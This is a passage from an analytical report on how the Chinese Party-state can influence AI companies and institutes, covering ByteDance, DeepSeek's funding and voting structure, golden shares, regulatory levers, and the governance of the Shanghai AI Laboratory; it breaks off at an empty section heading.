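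Ma describes the relationship as a negotiation in which the Party has the stronger position. Companies can join in eagerly when it helps them and do very little otherwise. Party bodies can begin, change or end the negotiation, and companies have no legal way to hold them to account. This description is plausible, and it is consistent with both loyalty signals and occasional commands. However, Ma's data measure whether Party organizations exist and when they began, while the claims about their influence rest on individual examples.

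### ByteDance after the 2018 closure

In 2018, the commercial interests of ByteDance, which now owns TikTok and the chatbot Doubao, conflicted with the authorities' wishes. Its news app, Jinri Toutiao, relied heavily on gossip and crude jokes. The founder, Zhang Yiming, told investors in 2017 that viewing fell sharply in internal tests whenever the app offered current affairs or science instead, according to Meng and Dai, reporters at the South China Morning Post.

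On 4 April 2018 the state media regulator announced "rectification measures" for the news app, as China Media Project recounts. Regulators shut ByteDance's joke app, Neihan Duanzi, on 10 April, according to Freedom House's *China Media Bulletin* (2018). Zhang posted a public apology at about 4 a.m. the next day. In *Tech shame in the new era*, Bandurski (2018) likened it to a political self-confession. Zhang attributed the company's problems partly to its weak grasp of the "four consciousnesses", a Xi Jinping slogan about political awareness and loyalty.

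ByteDance pledged to do more Party-building only after regulators had acted. A company that has just lost an app has good reason to promise whatever might protect its other products, so the pledges fit the loyalty account well. They could still have had practical effects, because a stronger Party organization would give officials another way to watch the company. But the pledges alone do not show that the Party committee gained control over business decisions.

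Later activities also look like signals of loyalty. China Digital Times, a site that tracks Chinese censorship, collected examples of campaigns by ByteDance's Party committee. One promoted using technology to boost patriotism, and another searched for descendants of revolutionary martyrs. The site interpreted the campaigns as part of ByteDance's attempts to appease the authorities after earlier trouble.

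The strongest evidence for command at ByteDance is a 2020 report that Zhang Fuping was both secretary of the Party committee and the company's chief editor, with responsibility for all content. Zhang reportedly told an internal Party training session in April 2018 that the internet must not become a platform for harmful information. Chinascope's *CCP Members Are the Backbone of ByteDance* summarizes the report, which was originally published by the Epoch Times. The newspaper said it had obtained an internal membership list, but it strongly opposes the Party, which makes the details less secure. If these details are correct, the Party secretary had real authority over content, but that authority came with the job of chief editor.

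### Yintao Yu's allegations

Yintao Yu joined ByteDance in 2017 and became its head of engineering in the United States, but the company dismissed him in 2018. In May 2023 he sued in California, alleging that ByteDance had fired him for complaining about illegal conduct. According to *TikTok parent ByteDance sued by former California executive* (Rosenblatt, 2023), his complaint also described a special committee controlled by the Chinese government. The committee allegedly had "supreme access" to all company data, including data stored in the United States, and kept that access after ByteDance restricted access for its own engineers in China.

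The following month he added details, alleging that Party members had used a "god credential" in 2018 to identify and locate protesters in Hong Kong (Rosenblatt, 2023, *'This was a backdoor'*). He said he had seen logs showing committee members examining users' locations and communications. ByteDance called the original allegations baseless and said he had worked there for less than a year, on an app it later discontinued.

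No court has decided whether such a committee existed. The deciding issue was whether Yintao Yu had to take his complaints to private arbitration. ByteDance produced agreements with his signatures, which he said were forged. According to Courthouse News' *TikTok whistleblower asks Ninth Circuit to vacate sanction order*, he also submitted a statement from an anonymous witness. At a hearing in October 2024, it emerged that the witness had never seen the statement and had not seen him sign any documents.

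In November 2024, days before a hearing on possible sanctions, the former ByteDance coder asked to drop the lawsuit and said he had agreed to arbitration, according to Bloomberg Law's *ByteDance Whistleblower Drops Suit on Eve of Sanctions Hearing* (2024). The judge ended the case in December anyway. Clough (2024) reported in *ByteDance Ex-Coder Perjured Himself In Suit, Judge Finds* that the judge had found he committed perjury and that she had sent the dispute to arbitration.

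He appealed, and in April 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal as moot because he had already taken part in arbitration for more than a year. The decision, *Yintao Yu v. Shuyi (Selene) Gao* (2026), left the sanctions order in place. The court refused a rehearing in May.

The allegations about the committee depend heavily on his word, and a judge found that he had lied under oath in the same case. They should carry very little weight unless someone else corroborates them. The fabricated evidence concerned the arbitration agreements, though, so it does not prove that the allegations about the committee were false.

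Even if the allegations were true, they would not describe an ordinary workplace Party organization, because the committee in the complaint did not work for ByteDance. They also mainly concern propaganda and access to data. Power to inspect a company's data is serious but different from power to decide whether the company trains a model.

### AI startups

The best-documented Party work at a leading AI startup is at StepFun, and it is quite mundane. StepFun's offices are in the AI Tower in Shanghai's West Bund district, where nearly 3,000 researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs work. The tower has a 2,200-square-metre Party and public service centre with yoga classes and resident cats. According to Xinhua, a Ms Cui, who oversees Party affairs at StepFun, assumed on her first visit that the centre was only for meetings and routine paperwork. When StepFun employees complained about the cost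 of parking and meals, the centre's staff negotiated discounts with the property managers and service providers.

The centre, which serves dozens of companies, arranged these discounts. StepFun's own Party organization, if it has one, may only have passed on the complaints. The centre also works with a nearby incubator to offer free temporary offices to startups waiting for permanent space. A young company could find that more valuable than cheaper parking, and it would have a reason to stay on good terms with the people who run the centre.

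The article promotes the Party's neighbourhood work, so it features helpful staff and satisfied employees. It is good evidence that StepFun has someone responsible for Party affairs and that the services exist. It does not show whether StepFun has a branch or a committee, who the secretary is, or whether that person attends management meetings. It also does not rule out a political role that neither the company nor Xinhua would advertise.

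People's Daily described Party committee meetings about a language model, a subject well beyond staff services. But managers can discuss a project in a Party committee and still make the decision elsewhere, especially if the committee and the group that decides share many members.

For the other leading AI companies, published lists of leaders and shareholders leave the role of any Party organization open. Different facts would help to establish that role at each company:

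- **iFlytek**, a speech-recognition company that also builds language models, has a Party member as its chief executive. It trades in Shenzhen, so the governance code for listed companies expects it to have a Party organization. Its charter would show whether the board must consult that organization.
- **Zhipu** listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 as a company incorporated in mainland China. Its articles of association are the natural place to look for a Party clause. A clause that only provides for a Party organization would mean little, while one that requires the board to consult it first would be a significant concession.
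- **MiniMax** also listed in Hong Kong that month, but still has a parent company registered abroad. The parent's charter could be silent about the Party even if the Chinese operating company has an active Party branch.
- **SenseTime**, an AI software company based in Hong Kong, has large operations on the mainland. A Party organization there would not necessarily have any role in the parent company's board.
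- **DeepSeek** and **Moonshot** have not listed their shares, so they publish much less about how they govern themselves. The most useful facts would be who the Party secretary is, if there is one, and whether that person also has a senior research or management job.

When a founder has considerable control over votes, as at DeepSeek and Moonshot, a Party organization can achieve less by persuading other directors, and the founder's own relationship with the Party matters more.

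### Party members among AI leaders

In February 2025 The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy, published a roster of 52 people who lead or shape Chinese AI. It marks only seven as members of the Communist Party:

- Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier who sits on the Politburo Standing Committee and is responsible for science and technology
- Yin Hejun, the Party secretary of the Ministry of Science and Technology
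- Lin Xin, a vice-minister at the same ministry
- Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-funded research institute (the same scientist as Wen Gao, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI)
- Huang Tiejun, a former president of the Beijing Academy of AI
- Liu Qingfeng, the chief executive of iFlytek

Four of the seven are senior officials, whose membership is unsurprising, and two have led state-backed laboratories. Liu is the only one who runs a company. WireScreen later sorted the people on the roster by occupation and placed 29 in companies that build models, run technology platforms, make chips or robots, or sell surveillance systems. Liu is the only one of the 29 marked as a Party member. The roster does not mark Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Jiang Daxin of StepFun, Yan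 Junjie of MiniMax or Zhang Peng of Zhipu.

One in 29 is about 3%, which is lower than the Party's share of the whole population. That may be partly because many of these executives studied or worked abroad. The roster may also miss some members. The Wire China compiled it from corporate documents, government statements, scholarly articles and media reports, and people who joined the Party as students may never have mentioned it publicly. For example, Ma lists Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, as a Party member, but the roster does not mark him. An unmarked executive may therefore still be a member.

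People can also gain political access without Party membership. Three people not marked as Party members hold or have held seats in China's national legislative or advisory bodies: Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the AI startup Baichuan; Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhu Songchun of Peking University. A seat brings them into contact with officials but does not put them under Party discipline.

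## State shares, votes and regulatory powers over private AI labs

The Chinese state can put pressure on a private AI lab without using the lab's Party organization. It can buy shares in the lab, and it can regulate companies in which it owns no shares. At the leading startups, its shares so far seem to bring little voting power. Its regulatory powers are much stronger, but most take effect when a company wants to release, sell or export something, and few apply to a model still in training.

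### What an investor can get for its money

An investor's economic interest is its share of the company's value. Voting rights let the investor take part in shareholders' decisions. A board seat gives its nominee one vote among the directors and access to what they know, and a veto lets the investor block particular decisions however everyone else votes. These often come together, but a company can separate them by writing special rights into its articles of association, or by putting another legal entity between itself and its investors so that they share in the profits without voting.

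Under China's Company Law, shareholders in a limited liability company such as DeepSeek vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the articles of association provide otherwise. Ordinary decisions need more than half the votes. Mergers and changes to the articles or the company's capital need two-thirds, so a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block them alone, while a smaller one needs other shareholders' support or a special right.

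### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek relied entirely on the personal wealth of its founder, Liang Wenfeng, until the spring of 2026, according to The Information. In June it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the main contributions. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. JD.com, NetEase and IDG Capital put in 3 billion each, and the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, put in 1 billion.

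The commercial investors put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages, rather than buying shares in DeepSeek itself, according to Reuters' *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026), which relays a report in The Information. The partnership held about 8.52% of DeepSeek in July, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). In a limited partnership, the limited partners supply money and a general partner runs the business. In *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, 刘 (2026) found from corporate records that the general partner here is a company in which Liang owns 99%. Tencent and the others therefore have an economic interest in DeepSeek, but Liang's company decides how the partnership votes.

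The investors also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek lists its shares sooner. In return they got financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026).

The national AI fund was reportedly the only exception, buying its shares directly, keeping its vote and avoiding the five-year restriction. The state had apparently considered a bigger role. Before the deal closed, The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* reported that the "Big Fund", the state's main semiconductor investor, was leading it. If that was the plan, it changed, because Liang ended up as the largest investor.

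### How much is a 0.28% vote worth?

The fund's stake follows from the price. A luggage maker with an indirect investment in DeepSeek had to disclose some of the terms, and Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) used its filing to put the company's value after the round at more than 350 billion yuan. Sacra, a research firm, gives 350.88 billion. The fund's contribution was closer to 980 million yuan than to the round figure of 1 billion, so its stake was:

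0.98 billion ÷ 350.88 billion ≈ 0.28%

The share register shows the same percentage. In August, WireScreen put Liang's economic interest at 81.6%, about 290 times that share. The gap in votes was even wider because Liang also controls the votes of the investors' partnership.

With a 0.28% stake, the fund cannot pass or block anything at a shareholders' meeting, or call an extraordinary meeting, which takes a tenth of the votes. As a direct shareholder, though, it can attend meetings, read their minutes and the company's financial reports, and ask a court to cancel a decision that broke the law or the articles. These rights would help the state follow what DeepSeek is doing but would not let it set a training schedule.

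If DeepSeek's articles of association gave the fund a special right, such as a veto over a foreign sale, the size of its stake would hardly matter. Press accounts of the deal mention the fund's vote and its freedom to sell, but no veto or board seat. That is only moderately reassuring, because the articles are not public and both sides might keep a sensitive right quiet. A prospectus for a Shanghai listing would have to disclose such rights, so outsiders may find out fairly soon.

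The fund could also have influence beyond its formal rights. If its managers call Liang with a request, he has to consider which other state bodies they talk to, and he could lose much more than the goodwill of a 0.28% shareholder by refusing. But officials could make the same request even if the state owned no shares.

### The second round

DeepSeek started raising money again within weeks. In July it told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to earlier investors, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Talks resumed in August, and the company eventually raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The new money went into a second partnership on similar terms. These investors have no votes either, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

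State-owned investors provided about 27% of DeepSeek's second funding round, compared with 2% of the first, according to figures from The Information summarised by Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology news site. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities and China Life. At the reported valuation, their investment bought about 4.6% of the company.

Almost all of that 4.6% is in the non-voting partnership. The AI fund directly invested another 1 billion yuan, which raised its stake to 0.3925% by 17 November, according to 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026). State-owned investors' economic interest in DeepSeek is therefore roughly twelve times their share of the votes.

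IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that Liang's own interest fell to about 67.42%. The new shares account for nearly all of the drop, so he does not seem to have sold any of his own. He holds 25.6% in his own name and controls the two investor partnerships, which together hold 24.3%. An older partnership, Ningbo Cheng'en, holds another 49.7%, and most of his indirect interest must be held through it. Reports that he kept control imply that he also directs its votes, in which case he controls every vote except the AI fund's.

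Some state investors may have wanted more than DeepSeek offered. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that one stayed out because its own rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. Others asked for better terms through their fund managers and were told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also vetted the investors and turned at least one away.

### Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax

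The other four leading startups have quite different owners. Most of the figures in the table come from WireScreen's August review. They cover each firm's Chinese operating company, except for MiniMax, where they cover the listed group.

| Company | Founder or leading group | State interest | Control of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | About 67% (November) | 0.39% with votes, roughly 4.5% without | Liang Wenfeng |
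| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1%, all of it indirect | Yang Zhilin, on the Chinese register |
| Zhipu | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | The eight, unless most other holders unite |
| StepFun | 99% on an outdated register | Shanghai state investors and China Life; percentages unknown | Unclear since April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of shares | No figure | Yan Junjie, with 72.1% of votes at listing |

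The state's interest in Moonshot is indirect and scattered. None of the thirteen direct shareholders of its Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen traced the funds and partnerships on the register to their owners and found eighteen government bodies that together hold 18.1%. The largest holder among them is the national pension reserve fund, with 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, the central agency that supervises state-owned enterprises has 1.3%, and the city of Yangzhou has 1%.

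Such indirect stakes give the state little voting power. If a city owns a fifth of an investment fund that owns a tenth of a lab, WireScreen would count the city's interest in the lab as 2%. But the fund's manager votes the whole tenth, and the city may have no say in how. Even if all eighteen bodies could vote their portions together, they would fall well short of the third needed to block a major decision. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, holds a majority on the Chinese register, but the company also has a parent abroad whose shareholder agreements could distribute power differently.

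State shares could matter more at Zhipu, because nobody has a majority. Eight shareholders who have agreed to act together hold 30.2%. Other investors could unite to defeat them in an ordinary vote, and the 8.4% held by government bodies and Tsinghua could decide a close contest, though there is no sign of one.

StepFun is the hardest to assess. In January 2026, Shanghai state investors and the state insurer China Life joined its funding round, and Yin Qi, who previously ran the AI company Megvii, became chairman. StepFun converted into a joint-stock company in April. The old ownership register, which lists its chief executive, Jiang Daxin, with a 99% shareholding, is no longer reliable. If the new one shows a large Shanghai stake, StepFun would be the startup whose owners could most easily pass on a city government's wishes.

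Yan Junjie holds a class of MiniMax shares that carries extra votes, which gave him 72.1% of the total vote when the company listed in January 2026. After a later sale, his investment vehicles held 22.7% of the shares. Alibaba, the largest outside shareholder with 12.6%, cannot outvote him.

In conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues learned that both central and local governments were seeking equity in startups (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Companies that hoped to expand abroad often resisted, because a state shareholder can make foreign customers and regulators wary.

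### Golden shares

Golden shares are small state shareholdings that carry special rights, such as a board seat or a veto. Chinese officials call them "special management shares" and have used them mainly at companies that publish news, video or users' posts.

The best-known example is ByteDance. In April 2021 a company owned by three state entities, one of them a fund under the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary. That subsidiary held important licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Jinri Toutiao. The state investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation. The Financial Times later reported that the subsidiary's articles of association gave this director a say in strategy, investment and who was in charge of content.

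Alibaba has a similar arrangement. In January 2023 a vehicle of the same fund took 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a subsidiary in Alibaba's digital media business, and the subsidiary appointed a new director at about the same time. In both cases the state bought shares in a subsidiary with content operations in China, not in the parent company.

A golden share that comes with one of three board seats lets an official be present before the company makes a decision, which a regulator outside the company usually cannot do. The other two directors can still outvote the official, so the share does not automatically bring control. If the company's articles also require the official's consent, the official can openly block a decision.

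The AI fund's stake in DeepSeek is small enough to be a golden share, and the state holds it directly, but so far there is no evidence that it carries the special rights that would make it one. The fund also paid the full market price, about 2 billion yuan over two rounds, so the purchase looks more like an ordinary investment with unusually good terms. The state could still ask for a golden share later in whichever subsidiary holds the licences for DeepSeek's chatbot, without changing the lab's main shareholder register.

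### Permission to launch, sell and export

Regulators can act against a lab whether or not the state owns any of it. Their most routine power is control over the registration that a model needs before its public launch. A company can lose a season of sales if registration is delayed. However, the 2023 rules on generative AI exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public, so they do not let the internet regulator halt an internal training run.

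Beijing can also stop the sale of an AI company that has moved its headquarters abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. The commission houses the office that conducts security reviews of foreign investment. Manus later raised $500 million on its own.

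This is probably the clearest recent case of the state overruling the owners of a private AI company on a decision worth billions. The state needed no shares or board seat, and there is no indication that it used a Party organization. But the decision concerned who could own the company, so it is weaker evidence of whether officials would intervene in research.

A restriction on exporting models would affect a lab's daily work more directly. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. Officials had earlier met large technology firms to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable ones, including models not yet released. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone in any country can download and run them. A strict control would end that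 practice for the best models.

Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that they faced no government pressure to stop publishing weights. Graylin offers three explanations: officials had not yet told the labs, the government was divided, or the planned restriction was narrower than reported. The last seems most likely to me on its face, because Xi Jinping publicly praised open-source AI in the same month as the conference.

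### Chips and stock listings

Labs need computing power all the time, so controlling it affects training more directly than registration does. Beijing does not fully control the supply. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs still train their best models largely on advanced Nvidia chips, which they access through partners abroad, while practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind. Washington therefore also has a good deal of power over the supply.

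Chinese officials can still decide what companies buy in China. The Financial Times reported that in September 2025 the internet regulator told large technology firms to stop buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Local governments also offer startups some computing power, offices and meetings with city leaders. A lab that trains its models in a state-linked data centre could lose access without any formal order to stop the research.

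While DeepSeek was raising its second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to Zhidongxi, and the company doubled its fundraising target. Two of the new investors, China Mobile and China Telecom, also run large cloud businesses. They might have more influence over DeepSeek as suppliers than as non-voting investors.

Stock listings also give regulators power over private AI labs, because officials can slow each stage of the process. DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare an offering on Shanghai's STAR Market, which accepts companies that are not yet profitable. Before a company can apply, a securities firm normally has to register that it is preparing the company for listing, according to 鞭牛士's *消息称DeepSeek已聘请中信证券进行上市辅导，冲刺IPO* (2026). The exchange then reviews the application, and the national securities regulator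 must approve the registration.

A delay to DeepSeek's listing would hold up proceeds that Liang reportedly wants to use for better share awards for researchers, whom ByteDance and Xiaomi have been hiring away. Investors from the June round would also have to wait, because an early listing would let them sell before their five-year restriction ends.

Listing abroad does not avoid Chinese regulators either. Mainland companies must file with the securities regulator before they list in Hong Kong or New York, and Graylin and colleagues report that Beijing is reluctant to see its leading firms list internationally. Moonshot has confidentially applied to list in Hong Kong. StepFun, another leading lab, decided to dismantle its foreign holding structure, which WireScreen attributes to regulatory pressure. Officials apparently did not need a shareholder vote of their own to bring about this change.

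### How independent is Liang Wenfeng?

Liang has strong protection from other shareholders, on terms few founders could get. He refused to negotiate with investors offering billions of yuan, suspended a funding round when he was annoyed, and kept control after raising more than 150 billion yuan in five months. Senior managers told prospective investors that research would come before short-term revenue.

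The evidence that he can resist officials is much weaker. In February 2025 Wang Hao, the Party secretary of Zhejiang province, met local technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud and the robot maker Unitree. DeepSeek, which is based in the province and had just become world-famous, was absent. In *Did DeepSeek turn down a government invite?* (2025), Trivium China guesses that the company declined, since officials would hardly have left it out. The guess is reasonable but unconfirmed, and a scheduling conflict could also explain the absence.

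Even if Liang did decline, the stakes were low. Trivium China suggests that the province had little to offer a company whose main problem was access to advanced chips, and notes that DeepSeek had accepted some invitations from national leaders, including Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang. If Liang turned down the provincial meeting, he seems to have judged that national officials mattered more. But the province still had some power over DeepSeek, since it reportedly screened the company's investors.

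Independence from officials would not necessarily make Liang more cautious about advanced AI. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he remained committed to pursuing AGI. If the state also wanted AGI quickly, he and officials might have little to disagree about, and his control of the votes would not help an employee who wanted to slow down.

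Liang pledged in at least one meeting with investors to keep developing open-source models. A better test of his independence would come if Beijing restricted the export of advanced models. He would then have to break that pledge or defy the government, and his votes at DeepSeek would not let him avoid the choice.

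## Who governs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI

The heads of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) do not own their institutes, which depend on government backing. They therefore lack the protection that Liang Wenfeng has at DeepSeek, where he can outvote every other shareholder. Their freedom depends on the institute's legal form, who appoints its head, and whether its Party committee can decide major matters. The leaders' names and much of BAAI's founding history are public. It is harder to establish who could dismiss either head, and for now we have to infer this mostly from general rules.

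### Director-led and committee-led institutes

Public institutions are state-run bodies such as universities, hospitals and many research institutes. They follow one of two leadership models. In a director-led institution, the administrative head is responsible for the work, while in a committee-led institution the head works under a Party committee that decides major matters.

Article 33 of the Party constitution covers both director-led and committee-led institutions. In China Daily's English version, the Party organization of a director-led institution should "play a key role". Article 32 uses the same phrase for workplace Party organizations of every kind, so a Party secretary in a director-led institute gets no clear power beyond the ordinary tasks of those organizations. In a committee-led institution, the Party organization "shall discuss and make decisions on major issues" and must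 also ensure that the head can fully exercise the powers of the post.

Suppose the head of a public AI institute wants to close its robotics group and give the group's processors to the language-model team. In a director-led institute, the head can decide this after any consultation the institute's rules require. The Party secretary can argue against the plan or complain to the next Party organization up, but cannot veto it. In a committee-led institute, closing a group would probably count as a major issue, so the head would have to take the plan to the Party committee. The head may sit on that committee, but has only one vote. If the committee approved the plan, the head would carry it out and settle the details.

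Rules other than the constitution determine which institutions belong to each group, and over the past decade they have moved more institutions under Party committees. Universities were already committee-led, and the Communist Party of China kept that system when it revised its university regulations in 2021. Public hospitals moved to committee leadership in 2018, and primary and secondary schools began to do so in 2022. Research institutes look like an obvious next candidate, since those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences have traditionally been led by their directors.

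In September 2026, the Communist Party of China's Organization Department and the Ministry of Science and Technology revised the rules on leaders of public research institutes for the first time in nine years. The new rules set separate requirements for the two top posts. A Party secretary should be politically strong and understand both Party work and the institute's field. An administrative head should be politically sound, meet a high professional standard and be able to organize major scientific projects.

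Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's newspaper, interviewed several institute leaders about the revision and reported no general switch to committee-led institutes. An editorial in the newspaper mentioned "improving" the Communist Party of China's leadership system, which is vague enough to include such a switch, but a change that large would probably have been the headline. The editorial also warned officials against managing research institutes like ordinary government offices and encouraged them to experiment with appointing leaders on contracts.

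The old rules allowed "exceptional promotion" of leaders, while the new ones let officials relax the normal qualifications, especially for people working on major national projects or key technologies. This would make it easier to put a young project leader in charge of an institute, which could matter if the state wanted quick results from it.

The Communist Party of China's 2022 regulations on leaders of public institutions put Party committees and their organization departments in charge of managing these leaders, including their selection and supervision. The regulations cover institutions that belong to Party committees or governments at the provincial level and above, or to their departments. Beijing and Shanghai both rank as provinces, so the regulations would cover a public institution that either city set up.

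Even in a director-led public institute, the Party normally has a large say in choosing the director. Moving to the committee-led model would change who decides whether to close the robotics group, but it would have much less effect on who can replace the director.

### How a new-type R&D institution works

New-type R&D institutions are state-backed research bodies with looser rules on staff and budgets than traditional state institutes. Under 2019 guidance from the Ministry of Science and Technology, they can register as public institutions, nonprofits or companies, so two institutions with the same label can be subject to different laws.

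A council, or a board in a company, makes the main decisions, and a director or president runs the daily work. The ministry wanted councils to include funders, people from industry, outside experts and representatives of the institution. A city government that funds an institute can therefore have a seat on the body that approves its plans. The charter, the institution's founding document, is supposed to specify how the council chooses its members and what it must approve.

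A nonprofit usually also has a supervising unit, the government body legally responsible for overseeing it. This unit reviews the nonprofit's application to register, makes a first check of its annual report and must approve changes to its charter. It has no general right to choose the nonprofit's research projects, but it is often part of the same city government that funds the nonprofit, so a director has good reason to follow its advice.

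The Party constitution gives Party organizations in nonprofits a modest role. They should spread and carry out Party policy, lead the trade union and similar groups, and guide their own members. The article on these organizations does not mention deciding major issues. Wu Hansheng's proposal that they vet some matters on political grounds would bring them closer to a real role in governance.

Legal form makes a considerable difference to who has authority:

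| Registered form | Who normally chooses the head | What the Party organization can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Public institution, director-led | Party and government bodies above it | No general right to decide research matters |
| Public institution, committee-led | Party and government bodies above it | Major issues |
| Nonprofit | The council, under the charter | No general right, though officials want it to vet some matters |
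| Company | Owners, usually through the board | Depends mainly on whether the state controls the company |

Two life-science institutes in Beijing illustrate the looser rules on staff. The Beijing News, a newspaper under the city committee of the Communist Party of China, reported in June 2026 that people call them "three-no" institutions because they have no staffing quota, no administrative rank and no fixed institutional grade. A traditional institute can hire permanent staff only up to the number of posts the government sets, while an institute without this quota can compete for scientists from abroad. Leaders of traditional institutes also often hold a rank equivalent to an official's, which affects their next job. A director without such a rank depends less on promotion within the state system.

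The older of the two, the National Institute of Biological Sciences, has published 71 papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* since 2005. Shao Feng, its deputy director, said the founders wanted to find a new way to run basic research in China and to attract young scientists back from abroad. But he added that researchers' freedom is not absolute. The institute looks for important problems when it hires and helps young group leaders choose a direction, so managers without an official rank can still steer research.

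Beijing has also loosened its control over research budgets, beginning with trials in 2018. People's Daily, the Communist Party of China's main newspaper, interviewed Jin Yidun, deputy head of a mobile communications institute in the city. Jin's applications used to run to three or four hundred pages, two-thirds of them about the budget, which had to be divided into 12 categories. Some researchers had to list business trips a year or two in advance. The funding section of a contract Jin signed in 2026 contained a single figure, 30 million yuan.

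Researchers can move such money between uses without asking for approval, as long as they don't spend it on prohibited items such as donations, investments, fines and degree courses for staff. One professor explained that money budgeted for one item can now buy another, provided that it is spent on the project. At an AI institute, a similar grant would let a project leader spend less on travel and more on computing time.

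The funder still has a good deal of power. Jin's project, on 6G mobile networks, has a budget of 150 million yuan over five years, but the money comes in annual payments. An institute that is free to decide how to spend this year's grant may still worry about whether next year's will arrive. This is a bigger concern for an AI institute than for most others because training large models is expensive.

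### Zhou Bowen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 and is one of the new-type R&D institutions, according to *Profile*, a short account of the lab by MERICS, a German think tank on China. Its director is Zhou Bowen. He spent 14 years at IBM and four at the online retailer JD.com, where he led AI research and the cloud business, according to *Bowen Zhou*, his online CV at Tsinghua University. He then founded the AI company Frontis.ai in December 2021.

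His CV dates his directorship from 1 April 2024, while MERICS gives July, most likely because he first appeared in public as director at that month's World AI Conference, where he gave his inaugural speech. The exact date hardly matters, but an appointment notice from that spring would be very useful because it would show which body signed it.

In August 2026 Zhou was still the lab's director and chief scientist, a chair professor at Tsinghua and the founder of Frontis.ai, according to TsinghuaC3I's *Bowen Zhou*, a profile from a Tsinghua research group. This combination would be unusual for a career official, and it suggests that the people who chose him wanted industry experience and accepted outside ties. Because he could return to a professorship or a company, he also has less to lose from a disagreement with the city than an official who depends on the city for his next post.

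Zhou has said more about how the lab makes scientific decisions than about who oversees it. In July 2026 he told 范 and 江 (2026), in *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当*, that academic committees were replacing the usual hierarchy of institute heads. Young researchers in each field nominate the members, who jointly set research directions, allocate resources and evaluate results. Zhou said that the committees ignore academic titles and consider only whether the work solves a real problem.

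The lab also has a centre for unusual ideas from junior staff. Applicants do not have to write a long proposal, but they must explain what is new about the idea. If the idea is accepted, they get extra computing power and staff. Zhou gave the example of a doctoral student whose idea won support. The student became a trainee researcher and led a larger team than some senior researchers did. Zhou said a project that proves an approach does not work also counts as a success, because it saves others the effort.

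If these committees work as Zhou describes, junior scientists at the lab have real influence over who gets processors, more than many researchers have in a company with a dominant founder. But 范 and 江 also relay Zhou's distinction between exploratory projects and the lab's "main-line tasks". Researchers pursue exploratory projects alongside the main-line tasks, and a successful one can become a main-line task itself. Zhou did not explain who sets the main-line tasks or whether a committee could cancel one. If the city or a ministry assigned the lab a task, the committees might only decide how to carry it out.

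The committees' authority also appears to come from the lab's management. A director who can create a committee can usually reorganize it, unless the charter protects it. Zhou's account is good evidence of how he wants the lab to run, but he was describing his own reform to journalists at a conference where the lab was launching a new research platform.

### Is it a national laboratory?

范 and 江 describe the Shanghai lab as a national-level "strategic scientific force". This political status does not by itself make the lab one of China's national laboratories, a small group of institutions at the top of the state's research system. Officials use similar words for different kinds of organizations. Ding Botao of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, writing in a bulletin on the Communist Party of China's propaganda work in Shanghai, counts national laboratories, research institutes and leading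 companies among the country's strategic forces. A private company could belong to that group without changing ownership.

The lab could still be connected to a national laboratory through shared leaders, staff, buildings or projects. If the two shared a budget, for instance, a central ministry could influence the Shanghai lab's work by changing the national laboratory's assignment, even if the city remained the lab's formal supervisor. A shared director would answer to two sets of superiors. The exact relationship is unclear, and it can't be inferred from the phrase "national-level".

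### What Shanghai's Party committee decided in July 2026

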